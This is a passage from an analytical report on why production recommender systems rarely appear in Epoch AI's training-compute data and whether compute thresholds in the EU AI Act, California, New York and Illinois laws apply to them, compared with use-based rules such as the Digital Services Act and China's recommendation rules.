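Epoch AI is also willing to estimate from thin evidence. Its early-2025 table gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Doubao-pro, a ByteDance language model. Epoch got that figure by multiplying a parameter count from an online post by a rough guess at the amount of training text. The table's figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are estimates based on benchmark scores.

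Neither method works for a recommender, because the parameter shortcut fails on embedding tables and companies do not evaluate their recommenders on the same tests. Estimating a recommender's training compute therefore requires either the FLOP per example and the amount of data, or details of the hardware and the training time.

Those figures are sometimes available. Wukong's were, and GEM's lacked only the length of the training run. Epoch AI labels its least certain estimates "speculative", which means they could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. An estimate for GEM based on an assumed training time would fall well within that margin. Missing totals do not explain why so few recommenders have an entry, although they make adding one more work.

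### Where Epoch AI looks

Epoch AI looks for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by monitoring benchmarks, scanning public repositories, searching the news in many languages and following announcements from prominent AI laboratories. These methods suit language models, whose developers publish benchmark scores and often release the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A production recommender's weights describe one company's users and items. They would be of little use to anyone else and could reveal a lot about the business, so companies have good reason to keep them private.

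Production recommenders are also hard to find through benchmarks. A model normally needs a leading result on a recognised benchmark to qualify as state of the art, but companies judge their recommenders by testing them on their own users. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a set of standard tasks for measuring training speed, notes that public recommendation datasets tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than industrial ones. The benchmark's first recommendation task used MovieLens-20M, which contains 20 million film ratings. Wukong's experiment used 146 billion examples, 7,300 times as many.

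Epoch AI's criteria also allow other convincing evidence, such as a high-quality study of user preferences. HSTU's live test is roughly this kind of evidence, but it compared HSTU only with Meta's previous model, so it does not show that HSTU was the best recommender in the world.

Biology is also a specialised field, yet it has 18 times as many entries as recommendation. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the full dataset includes models found during the institute's research on AI for biology. Biology researchers also tend to publish more, so Epoch AI's extra attention to the field probably explains only part of the difference. Still, a search through the engineering papers of Meta, Kuaishou, ByteDance and Alibaba would probably add dozens of recommenders, most of them below 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's choice of where to look is therefore the most important cause of the shortage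 and the easiest to fix.

### Unnamed models and endless training

Many published recommenders have no proper name. Acun and colleagues call three of Facebook's production models M1, M2 and M3, and Mudigere and colleagues use letters. With such labels, it is hard to tell whether two papers describe the same model, or which product it served. HSTU and Wukong are names of designs that a company can train in many sizes, whereas a database entry describes one trained model. Naming was a bigger obstacle before 2024 than it is now, because GEM and OneRec are names of particular systems in service.

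Continuous training is also hard to record in the database. Epoch AI records a publication, a date and a set of training details for each model. The dataset was first created for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which counted only the final training run. A recommender that keeps learning has no final run in that sense.

But Epoch AI has dealt with similar problems in language models. Its early-2025 table includes Reka Core, whose developer had written that the model "has not finished training and is still improving". Epoch AI assumed two months of training on about 5,000 GPUs and entered 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. SEA-LION v3, a model for Southeast Asian languages, was built on a Llama model, so Epoch AI added the compute of two later training stages to the compute used to train the Llama model.

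Epoch AI could use the same methods for a recommender, either entering the total up to a stated date or assuming a training period and marking the result as speculative. Treating GEM like Reka Core, with 60 days at the estimated daily rate, would give 0.5–1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. *BagPipe* (2022), a paper on speeding up offline training, notes that many recommenders also have a separate offline run, which Epoch AI could record by itself. Continuous training is therefore a weak reason to leave recommenders out, although it makes their entries less precise.

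### Recommenders in the early studies

Epoch AI's early studies included recommenders but grouped them with other fields. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and put every domain with fewer than ten systems into a category called "Other", which combined recommenders with speech, drawing, driving, robotics and several more. The category had 19 systems from 2009 to 2022, too few to show a separate trend for recommenders. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset favoured academic publications and that less information was available about closed commercial systems.

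Villalobos and colleagues instead studied the parameter counts of 238 models. They also put recommenders under "Other", but recommenders influenced the results more. They concluded that language and recommendation models had driven a huge increase in model size over the previous two years.

For recommenders, that increase was mainly in embedding tables. Villalobos and colleagues recognised the same problem with Word2Vec, a language model from the early 2010s that consists of word embeddings. They treated its largest version as an outlier because it differed so much from other language models. The same reasoning would apply to a recommender with trillions of sparse parameters.

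A chart of model sizes can therefore be misleading about compute. *BagPipe* contrasts GPT-3 with a Meta recommender that has 69 times as many parameters, apparently model-F, which does very little arithmetic per example. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues enlarged only Wukong's dense network, which raised the computation per example about 200-fold but the total number of parameters by less than 3%.

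Across Epoch AI's data, parameters and compute usually rise together. Malik found a correlation of 0.89 between them on logarithmic scales, so a reader can roughly estimate one from the other for most entries, but not for a recommender. Very large parameter counts also distort averages. Without the largest entry in Malik's copy, which has 100 trillion parameters, the average would fall from 106 billion to about 58 billion. Malik does not name that model, but its size suggests either embedding tables or a network that uses a small fraction of its parameters at a time.

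Sparse parameters do not explain why recommenders are missing from the database. If anything, they should make recommenders easier to notice, because Epoch AI scans repositories especially for models with more than one billion parameters.

### Would adding them move the frontier?

Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. A month of training GEM uses roughly a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute or less. Even a full year of training HSTU would have used less than 1% of the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the model with the most training compute in early 2024.

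A full year of GEM training at its present speed would have ranked between second and eighth in the early-2025 table. But GEM reached that speed only in 2026, when competing models used more compute. Most leading developers keep their compute secret, so it is unclear whether a year of GEM training would make the top ten now. Even if it did, adding one model below the record would barely change a trend fitted to dozens of models.

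Meta may have trained larger recommenders than it has described, but probably none used as much compute as a frontier language model. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would take about 130,000 B200s, assuming GEM's MFU and the chip's nominal peak throughput. That is equivalent to more than a third of the chips that Epoch AI assigned to Meta's core business at the end of 2025. Those chips also had to serve billions of users and train thousands of other models.

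### The count of large models

The number of models above 10^23 FLOP is much more sensitive, because it depends on how one treats continuous training. If only a single run counts, GEM is the only recommender with a published description that clearly qualifies. If a year of updates counts, the bar is surprisingly low:

10^23 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP per day,

which about 15 H100s can do at an MFU of 22%.

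Suppose that 1,000 of the roughly 20,000 models Meta was updating in 2025 each kept 15 H100s busy all year. Together, these models would need 15,000 H100s, less than 2% of the core business's estimated fleet, and each would use more than 10^23 FLOP. Malik's copy listed 491 large-scale models worldwide, so adding these 1,000 from one company would triple the list, and language models would no longer be the large majority.

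Epoch AI would probably not add all 1,000, because most internal recommenders have no public documentation, and when a developer has many related models, Epoch generally includes only the one that used the most compute. But the example shows that the published count of large models covers only those with a public profile.

Adding recommenders would also change the averages. Sevilla and colleagues expected that adding more small, little-cited models would lower their trend line and make recent growth look faster, because ordinary models had been doubling their compute every six months and the largest only every ten months. Recommenders could make growth look slower if Epoch AI added them only for recent years. For example, if 50 notable models from a recent year had a geometric mean of 10^24 FLOP, adding ten recommenders at 10^22 FLOP each would reduce that mean by more than half, and growth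 since earlier years would appear slower.

Our World in Data's chart *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data, so it also omits any recommender that Epoch AI leaves out. By the middle estimate above, recommendation had about 13% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, though the few recommenders in such a chart might lead a reader to think it uses very little computing. To estimate how much computing recommendation uses, Epoch AI's data on who uses those chips are a better guide than a list of models, because they include the chips that serve users and the many training runs too small to be listed.

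## Do laws based on compute thresholds apply to recommenders?

The compute thresholds in the laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois do not appear to cover ordinary recommenders. Each threshold is a number of FLOP that applies only to general-purpose models, so a recommender can exceed it without being covered. Three earlier American texts were not limited to general-purpose models and would probably have covered a large enough recommender, but none of them is in force.

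To see how the definitions apply, suppose a social media company trains two recommenders from scratch, one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the other with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. GEM would use the smaller amount in about six to eleven months at its estimated rate. Both recommenders take a person's history as input and output the probabilities of clicks, likes and purchases.

### The European Union

The 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act applies only to "general-purpose AI models". Article 3(63) defines these as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many other systems. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

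Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as having systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act does not explain how to measure generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a working test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The two hypothetical recommenders use 300 and 2,000 times that much compute. But they output probabilities, so they do not meet the second condition, and the 10^25 FLOP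 threshold does not apply to them.

The guidelines do not discuss recommenders, but they do discuss a model for playing chess or video games and a model of the weather, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. The Commission considers both out of scope because they cannot generate language, images or video and can do only a narrow set of tasks. The same reasoning excludes a model that ranks advertisements, however much compute is used to train it.

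The test is only indicative. In exceptional cases, a model that fails it can still count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, could support a different reading. Under that recital, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning from patterns in the data itself, for example by predicting the next word in a text, without human-added labels. HSTU learns from sequences of user actions in a rather similar way, and it has well over a billion parameters if the sparse ones count, so the recital, read alone, might cover it. However, the definition in Article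 3(63) requires that a model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a company could reasonably argue that predicting clicks, likes and purchases is one task with several outputs.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. As Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the criteria include the number of users. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot designate a recommender that isn't general-purpose, however many users it has. The Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions a model's "reach", but again only for general-purpose models.

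Using a recommender only internally would probably not exempt it from these rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can place a model on the market by using it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others. Ranking a public feed seems to qualify. The recommender instead falls outside the rules because of its capabilities.

### California, New York and Illinois

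California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than that amount. A foundation model must meet three conditions:

- its developer trained it on a broad data set
- its developer designed it for generality of output
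- it is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

New York adopted the same definition in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. Illinois adopted it in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). All three states would therefore treat the hypothetical recommenders the same way. The smaller one is below 10^26 FLOP, so it doesn't meet the definition. The larger one has twice the required amount, so whether it meets the definition depends on the three conditions.

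GEM might meet the first condition, that the training data be broad. The statutes do not define "broad", and the behaviour of billions of people covers subjects from recipes to politics, although it is all one kind of record. The second condition, generality of output, is much harder to meet because GEM produces a list of probabilities. It is also doubtful that GEM meets the third, adaptability, because the hundreds of smaller models it helps to train all select advertisements. A model must meet all three conditions, so failing the second would exclude it.

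Other parts of these laws would not exclude a recommender that a large platform trains itself. California's definition of an artificial intelligence model includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a virtual environment, which is broad enough to cover a recommender. The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which a large platform easily exceeds. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law exempts companies that only use or build on other developers' models. This exemption could cover a shop that rents its recommender, but not a platform that trains its own.

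If the larger recommender did count as a frontier model, the duties would fit it badly, because the developer of a feed-ranking model would have little to report on the risks they cover. The duties concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

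### Earlier rules for any kind of model

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, appears to have been broader. Heim and Koessler quote its interim reporting rule, which applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. On its face, this wording included the larger hypothetical recommender. The company would have had to tell the government about the training, describe how it protected the model's weights and share the results of its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

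This reading is uncertain because the reporting section as a whole concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined partly by their broad training data and wide applicability. A company could have argued that "any model" meant any model of that kind. Nobody seems to have tested this argument. Heim and Koessler found that no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024.

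The same rule set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Compute thresholds can therefore also cover specialized models, and a legislature could in principle write one for recommenders.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also defined the models it covered by compute and cost. An analysis by the California State Assembly says that from 2027, a "covered model" would have been any AI model that was trained with more compute than a threshold set by a new state agency and cost more than $100 million to train. This part of the definition did not require the model to be general-purpose.

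The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed on December 19, 2025, is the clearest case of a compute-threshold law that could apply to recommenders. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined artificial intelligence to include systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". It defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A company could "deploy" such a model just by using it.

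The larger hypothetical recommender would have qualified. Its training would cost about $330 million at the earlier price of $1.30 per H100-hour and an MFU of 22%. At the 40% MFU typical of language models, it would still cost about $180 million.

New York then narrowed the Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, on March 27, 2026, the governor signed an amendment negotiated with lawmakers, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment removed recommenders from the Act's scope by replacing "artificial intelligence model" with "foundation model" in the definition of a frontier model. Their removal may have been a side effect of adopting California's wording, since the amended Act's legislative findings do not mention recommenders.

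No federal compute threshold has replaced the one in the revoked order. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that a later executive order created a voluntary system for "frontier models" but left the director of the National Security Agency to decide the amount of compute. Congress had not enacted a threshold by early December 2026. Whether a future federal law covers recommenders will depend mainly on whether it refers to any AI model or only to foundation models.

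### Amount and generality

The table applies each rule to the two hypothetical recommenders. "Amount" means the recommender has too little training compute, and "generality" means it is the wrong kind of model.

| Rule | Number of FLOP | Kind of model | Recommender with 3 × 10^25 | Recommender with 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10^23, indicative | General-purpose; normally generates language, images or video | Excluded by generality | Excluded by generality |
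| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | General-purpose | Excluded by generality | Excluded by generality |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Foundation model | Excluded by both | Excluded by generality |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | Foundation model | Excluded by both | Excluded by generality |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Foundation model | Excluded by both | Excluded by generality |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | 10^26 and over $100 million | Any AI model | Excluded by amount | Covered |
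| Executive Order 14110, interim rule, revoked | 10^26 | "Any model" | Excluded by amount | Probably covered |

The generality test therefore keeps very large recommenders outside these laws. Removing it from the EU's rule on systemic risk would bring in both hypothetical models, and removing it from the state laws would bring in the larger one. Lowering the compute threshold but keeping the generality test would bring in neither.

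The compute thresholds alone would exclude most real recommenders. The runs of Wukong, OneRec and TokenMixer-Large are all estimated at below 10^23 FLOP. GEM is the main exception, since at its estimated rate it would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. In the EU, GEM is therefore probably excluded only because it is not general enough, while in the three states its compute may also be too low for now.

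Officials can update the thresholds in the EU and California, but neither process is designed to extend the law to a different kind of model, and the generality test would remain. The Commission can change the EU's threshold to keep up with technology. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier".

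### How the laws count continuous training

Continuous training could take a recommender's total compute past a threshold long after release. Under the EU guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model, even after release. A provider that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP must still monitor the total throughout the model's life. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

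The Act itself is a little less clear. Recital 111 counts computation intended to improve a model "prior to deployment", which could mean before the first release only, or before the release of each updated version of a recommender. The Commission's instruction to keep monitoring suggests that the Commission would keep counting after the first release.

The three state laws include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. It is unclear whether a small hourly update is a material modification. Suppose the smaller hypothetical recommender continues training at 10^23 FLOP per day after its initial 3 × 10^25. One hour adds about 0.01% to the total, but a year more than doubles it:

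(10^26 − 3 × 10^25) ÷ 10^23 = 700 days to reach the state threshold.

The recommender would pass 10^26 FLOP in just under two years if regulators added up its updates, but would never pass it if they treated each update as too small to matter. Either way, an ordinary recommender's legal status would not change, because these laws count modifications to a "preceding foundation model", and an ordinary recommender was never a foundation model. The uncertainty could matter, however, for a general-purpose model that its developer keeps updating.

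The first RAISE Act handled continuous training less well, because it based a model's cost on the "final training run", and a continuously trained model has no final run. A company could have argued that only the initial run counted, or that the cost couldn't be determined until it retired the model.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. For general-purpose models, fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and developers may repeat it many times, so measuring each version would take a lot of work for little gain. With recommenders, later training can use much more compute than the initial run. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 models, it used 12 times as much after a year, so a rule that counted only pre-training would miss most of the compute.

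A company that had to report a recommender's compute could estimate it from the hardware or from the FLOP per example, as the Commission's annex accepts both. The annex offers the shortcut based on parameter count only for certain dense language models. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, and operations in every number format count equally.

Distillation also affects the total. Under the Commission's guidelines, a student model's total need not include the compute used to train its teacher, but it might have to include the compute used to produce the teacher's predictions, if those count as private synthetic data. The first RAISE Act was stricter in one respect, because it treated a student of a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million and it had similar capabilities. At the same price and MFU as before, $5 million buys about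 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the small models that answer ad requests are likely to need.

### Recommenders made from language models

The generality test is harder to apply when a company builds a recommender by continuing to train a language model. Suppose a company trains a language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 6 × 10^25 to train it on users' behaviour. The state laws count both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold. If the model can still write text, answer questions and produce code, it is probably still a foundation model. If the company has replaced its text output with probabilities of clicks, the argument that the model is general is much weaker.

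The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. It generates text and exceeds 10^23 FLOP, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A language model that had become good only at choosing videos could be exempt for the same reason, although the transcription model was specialised from the start. The Commission also treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so turning one version of a language model into a recommender would not necessarily end the provider's duties.

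According to the Commission's FAQ, a platform that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Continuous training at 10^23 FLOP per day would reach that in a little over four months, but the modified model would also have to be general-purpose.

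These cases may become common. Meta is already developing "LLM-native" recommenders, and ranking feeds will not exempt such a model if it can also chat with people. The compute thresholds would then cover some recommenders because of their abilities beyond ranking.

### Why the omission may be right

Compute thresholds are meant to select models whose general abilities could be dangerous. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as a simple but imprecise way to do this in advance, using training compute as a proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler reason that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable, and that more capable models tend to pose greater risks. They acknowledge that each link is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

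The scaling studies of HSTU, Wukong and Kunlun found that the link between training compute and performance holds fairly well for recommenders. But better performance at recommending doesn't imply more dangerous capabilities. A recommender trained with 10^27 FLOP would presumably be very good at recommending, but that is no reason to test whether it can help someone make a weapon.

Heim and Koessler suggest two considerations for setting separate thresholds for specialised models. Compute should be strongly related to risk in the field, and the number of developers covered should be manageable. A recommender threshold would do poorly on the first, because no published scaling law relates a recommender's compute to harm.

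A threshold of 10^23 FLOP could cover thousands of recommenders, since about 15 H100s can pass it in a year. Passing 10^25 FLOP in a year would take about 1,500 H100s, so a threshold at that level would probably cover only the largest recommenders at a few companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 foundation models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Adding recommenders at that level would be manageable, but compute would still be a poor guide to their risks.

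The generality test also keeps the frontier laws focused. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that regulators should concentrate on the most advanced models because dangerous new capabilities are likely to appear there first, and that compute is the way to identify those models. An agency that also had to read safety reports about video rankings would have less time for the models the law is mainly about.

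### Why reach may matter more

An argument against relying on compute thresholds is that a recommender's effects depend on how many people see its choices and what it rewards, so a small model can influence a very large public. OneRec chooses videos for a large part of Kuaishou's audience, but a rule based on compute would not cover its initial training run, even if the rule didn't require models to be general-purpose.

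In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) criticizes compute thresholds in general, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She also notes that no model in use at the time met the executive order's threshold, which she takes to show that the order emphasized unforeseen risks from future models instead of the harms of those already deployed. Her criticism applies to recommenders too, since billions of people already use them.

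Platforms split their computing among many models, which makes the mismatch worse. If Meta trained its recommenders on 250,000 H100s all year at an MFU of 20%, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, 16 times the states' threshold. Divided equally among 20,000 models, that is 8 × 10^22 FLOP each, below even the EU's lowest number. The real division is very uneven, as GEM shows, but a threshold for single models is a poor measure of a company that influences people through thousands of them.

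Better algorithms weaken the thresholds further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes them as the most widely discussed threat to compute-based rules, because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. ULTRA-HSTU's improvement on HSTU is an example among recommenders. Language models raise the same problem, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. The state thresholds would therefore miss many highly capable models if their developers had no larger models.

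Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism overlooks the limited purpose of a threshold. They regard a threshold as an initial filter for finding general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, and argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Risks that come from how people use a system, such as discrimination in hiring, need rules about that use. The AI Act, for example, already classes AI systems for targeting job advertisements as high-risk, whatever their training compute.

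This reply is a convincing defence of the thresholds, but it relies on other laws to regulate recommenders. Where those laws are weak, excluding recommenders from the AI statutes leaves a gap in regulation.

Heim and Koessler also suggest combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. They object to using the number of users as an initial filter because nobody knows it before deployment, when a regulator may want to impose safeguards. This problem is serious for a new chatbot but much less so for a recommender, because a platform such as Instagram usually has its users before it trains a new ranking model.

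A law could also count the compute used to serve people. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers adding this to the thresholds for language models and points out that the total would then depend on how people used the model as well as on the model itself. This would be useful for a recommender, because serving compute rises with the number of requests. But methods such as M-FALCON can cut a platform's serving compute many times over without reducing its number of users. Counting users directly is simpler and harder to distort.

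Recommenders' reach is therefore a good reason to regulate them, but extending the existing compute thresholds to them would be a poor way to do it. Most recommenders would still fall below the thresholds, and those above would face duties written to address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Rules based on use

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already regulates recommenders by audience size. Article 33 applies the strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Heim and Koessler cite this user threshold as another easily measured filter that, like a compute threshold, leads to closer scrutiny.

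Some of the duties also apply to platforms below that number. Under Article 27, online platforms that use recommenders must explain the main parameters in their terms and conditions, including why some criteria matter more than others. If users can choose between ways of ordering content, the platform must make the choice easy to find. Small companies are generally exempt.

Platforms above 45 million users must do a good deal more:

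- Under Article 34, they must assess systemic risks at least once a year, including effects on fundamental rights, public debate, elections and the protection of children. They must consider how their recommenders and advertising systems contribute.
- Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for instance by testing and changing their recommenders.
- Article 37 requires an independent audit every year.
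- Article 38 requires at least one option for each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.
- Under Article 40, they must explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders to regulators on request.

The DSA applies to a service, so it avoids most of the difficulties of counting compute. Its duties do not depend on whether a platform trains one giant model or a thousand small ones, when a training run ends, or whether a teacher model's FLOP count toward its student's total. A recommender trained with 10^21 FLOP is subject to all of these duties if it ranks the feed of a platform with 100 million EU users, while the hypothetical recommender with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is subject only to the lighter ones if its platform has 5 million. GEM is relevant to Meta's risk assessments even though it never handles user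 requests directly.

A threshold based on users also has gaps. The DSA's rules for online platforms cover services that publish content their users provide. A streaming service such as Disney+, which shows films it has chosen and licensed, is generally not an online platform, so these rules do not apply to its recommender, however many people watch. Platforms just below the threshold of 45 million users also do not have to carry out the annual risk assessment, though one with 44 million users may have nearly the same influence as one with 46 million.

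China regulates recommendation more directly. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation in internet services took effect on March 1, 2022, and cover personalised feeds, rankings, search filters and the systems that assign work to delivery drivers. They have no threshold for compute or number of users. Providers must tell people that they use such algorithms, explain the basic principles, and offer either an option that does not use personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. The rules forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and include special protections for children, older people and workers.

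The Chinese rules place further duties on providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people. These providers must register their algorithms with the authorities within ten working days of launch and carry out a security assessment. Douyin and Kuaishou are obvious candidates, whatever the size of their models. The test is broader than the DSA's, which counts monthly users, because a fairly small news app could meet it. It is also vaguer, because officials largely decide whether a service can mobilise the public. The rules also require recommenders to promote "mainstream values", so they serve political control of content as well as the protection of users.
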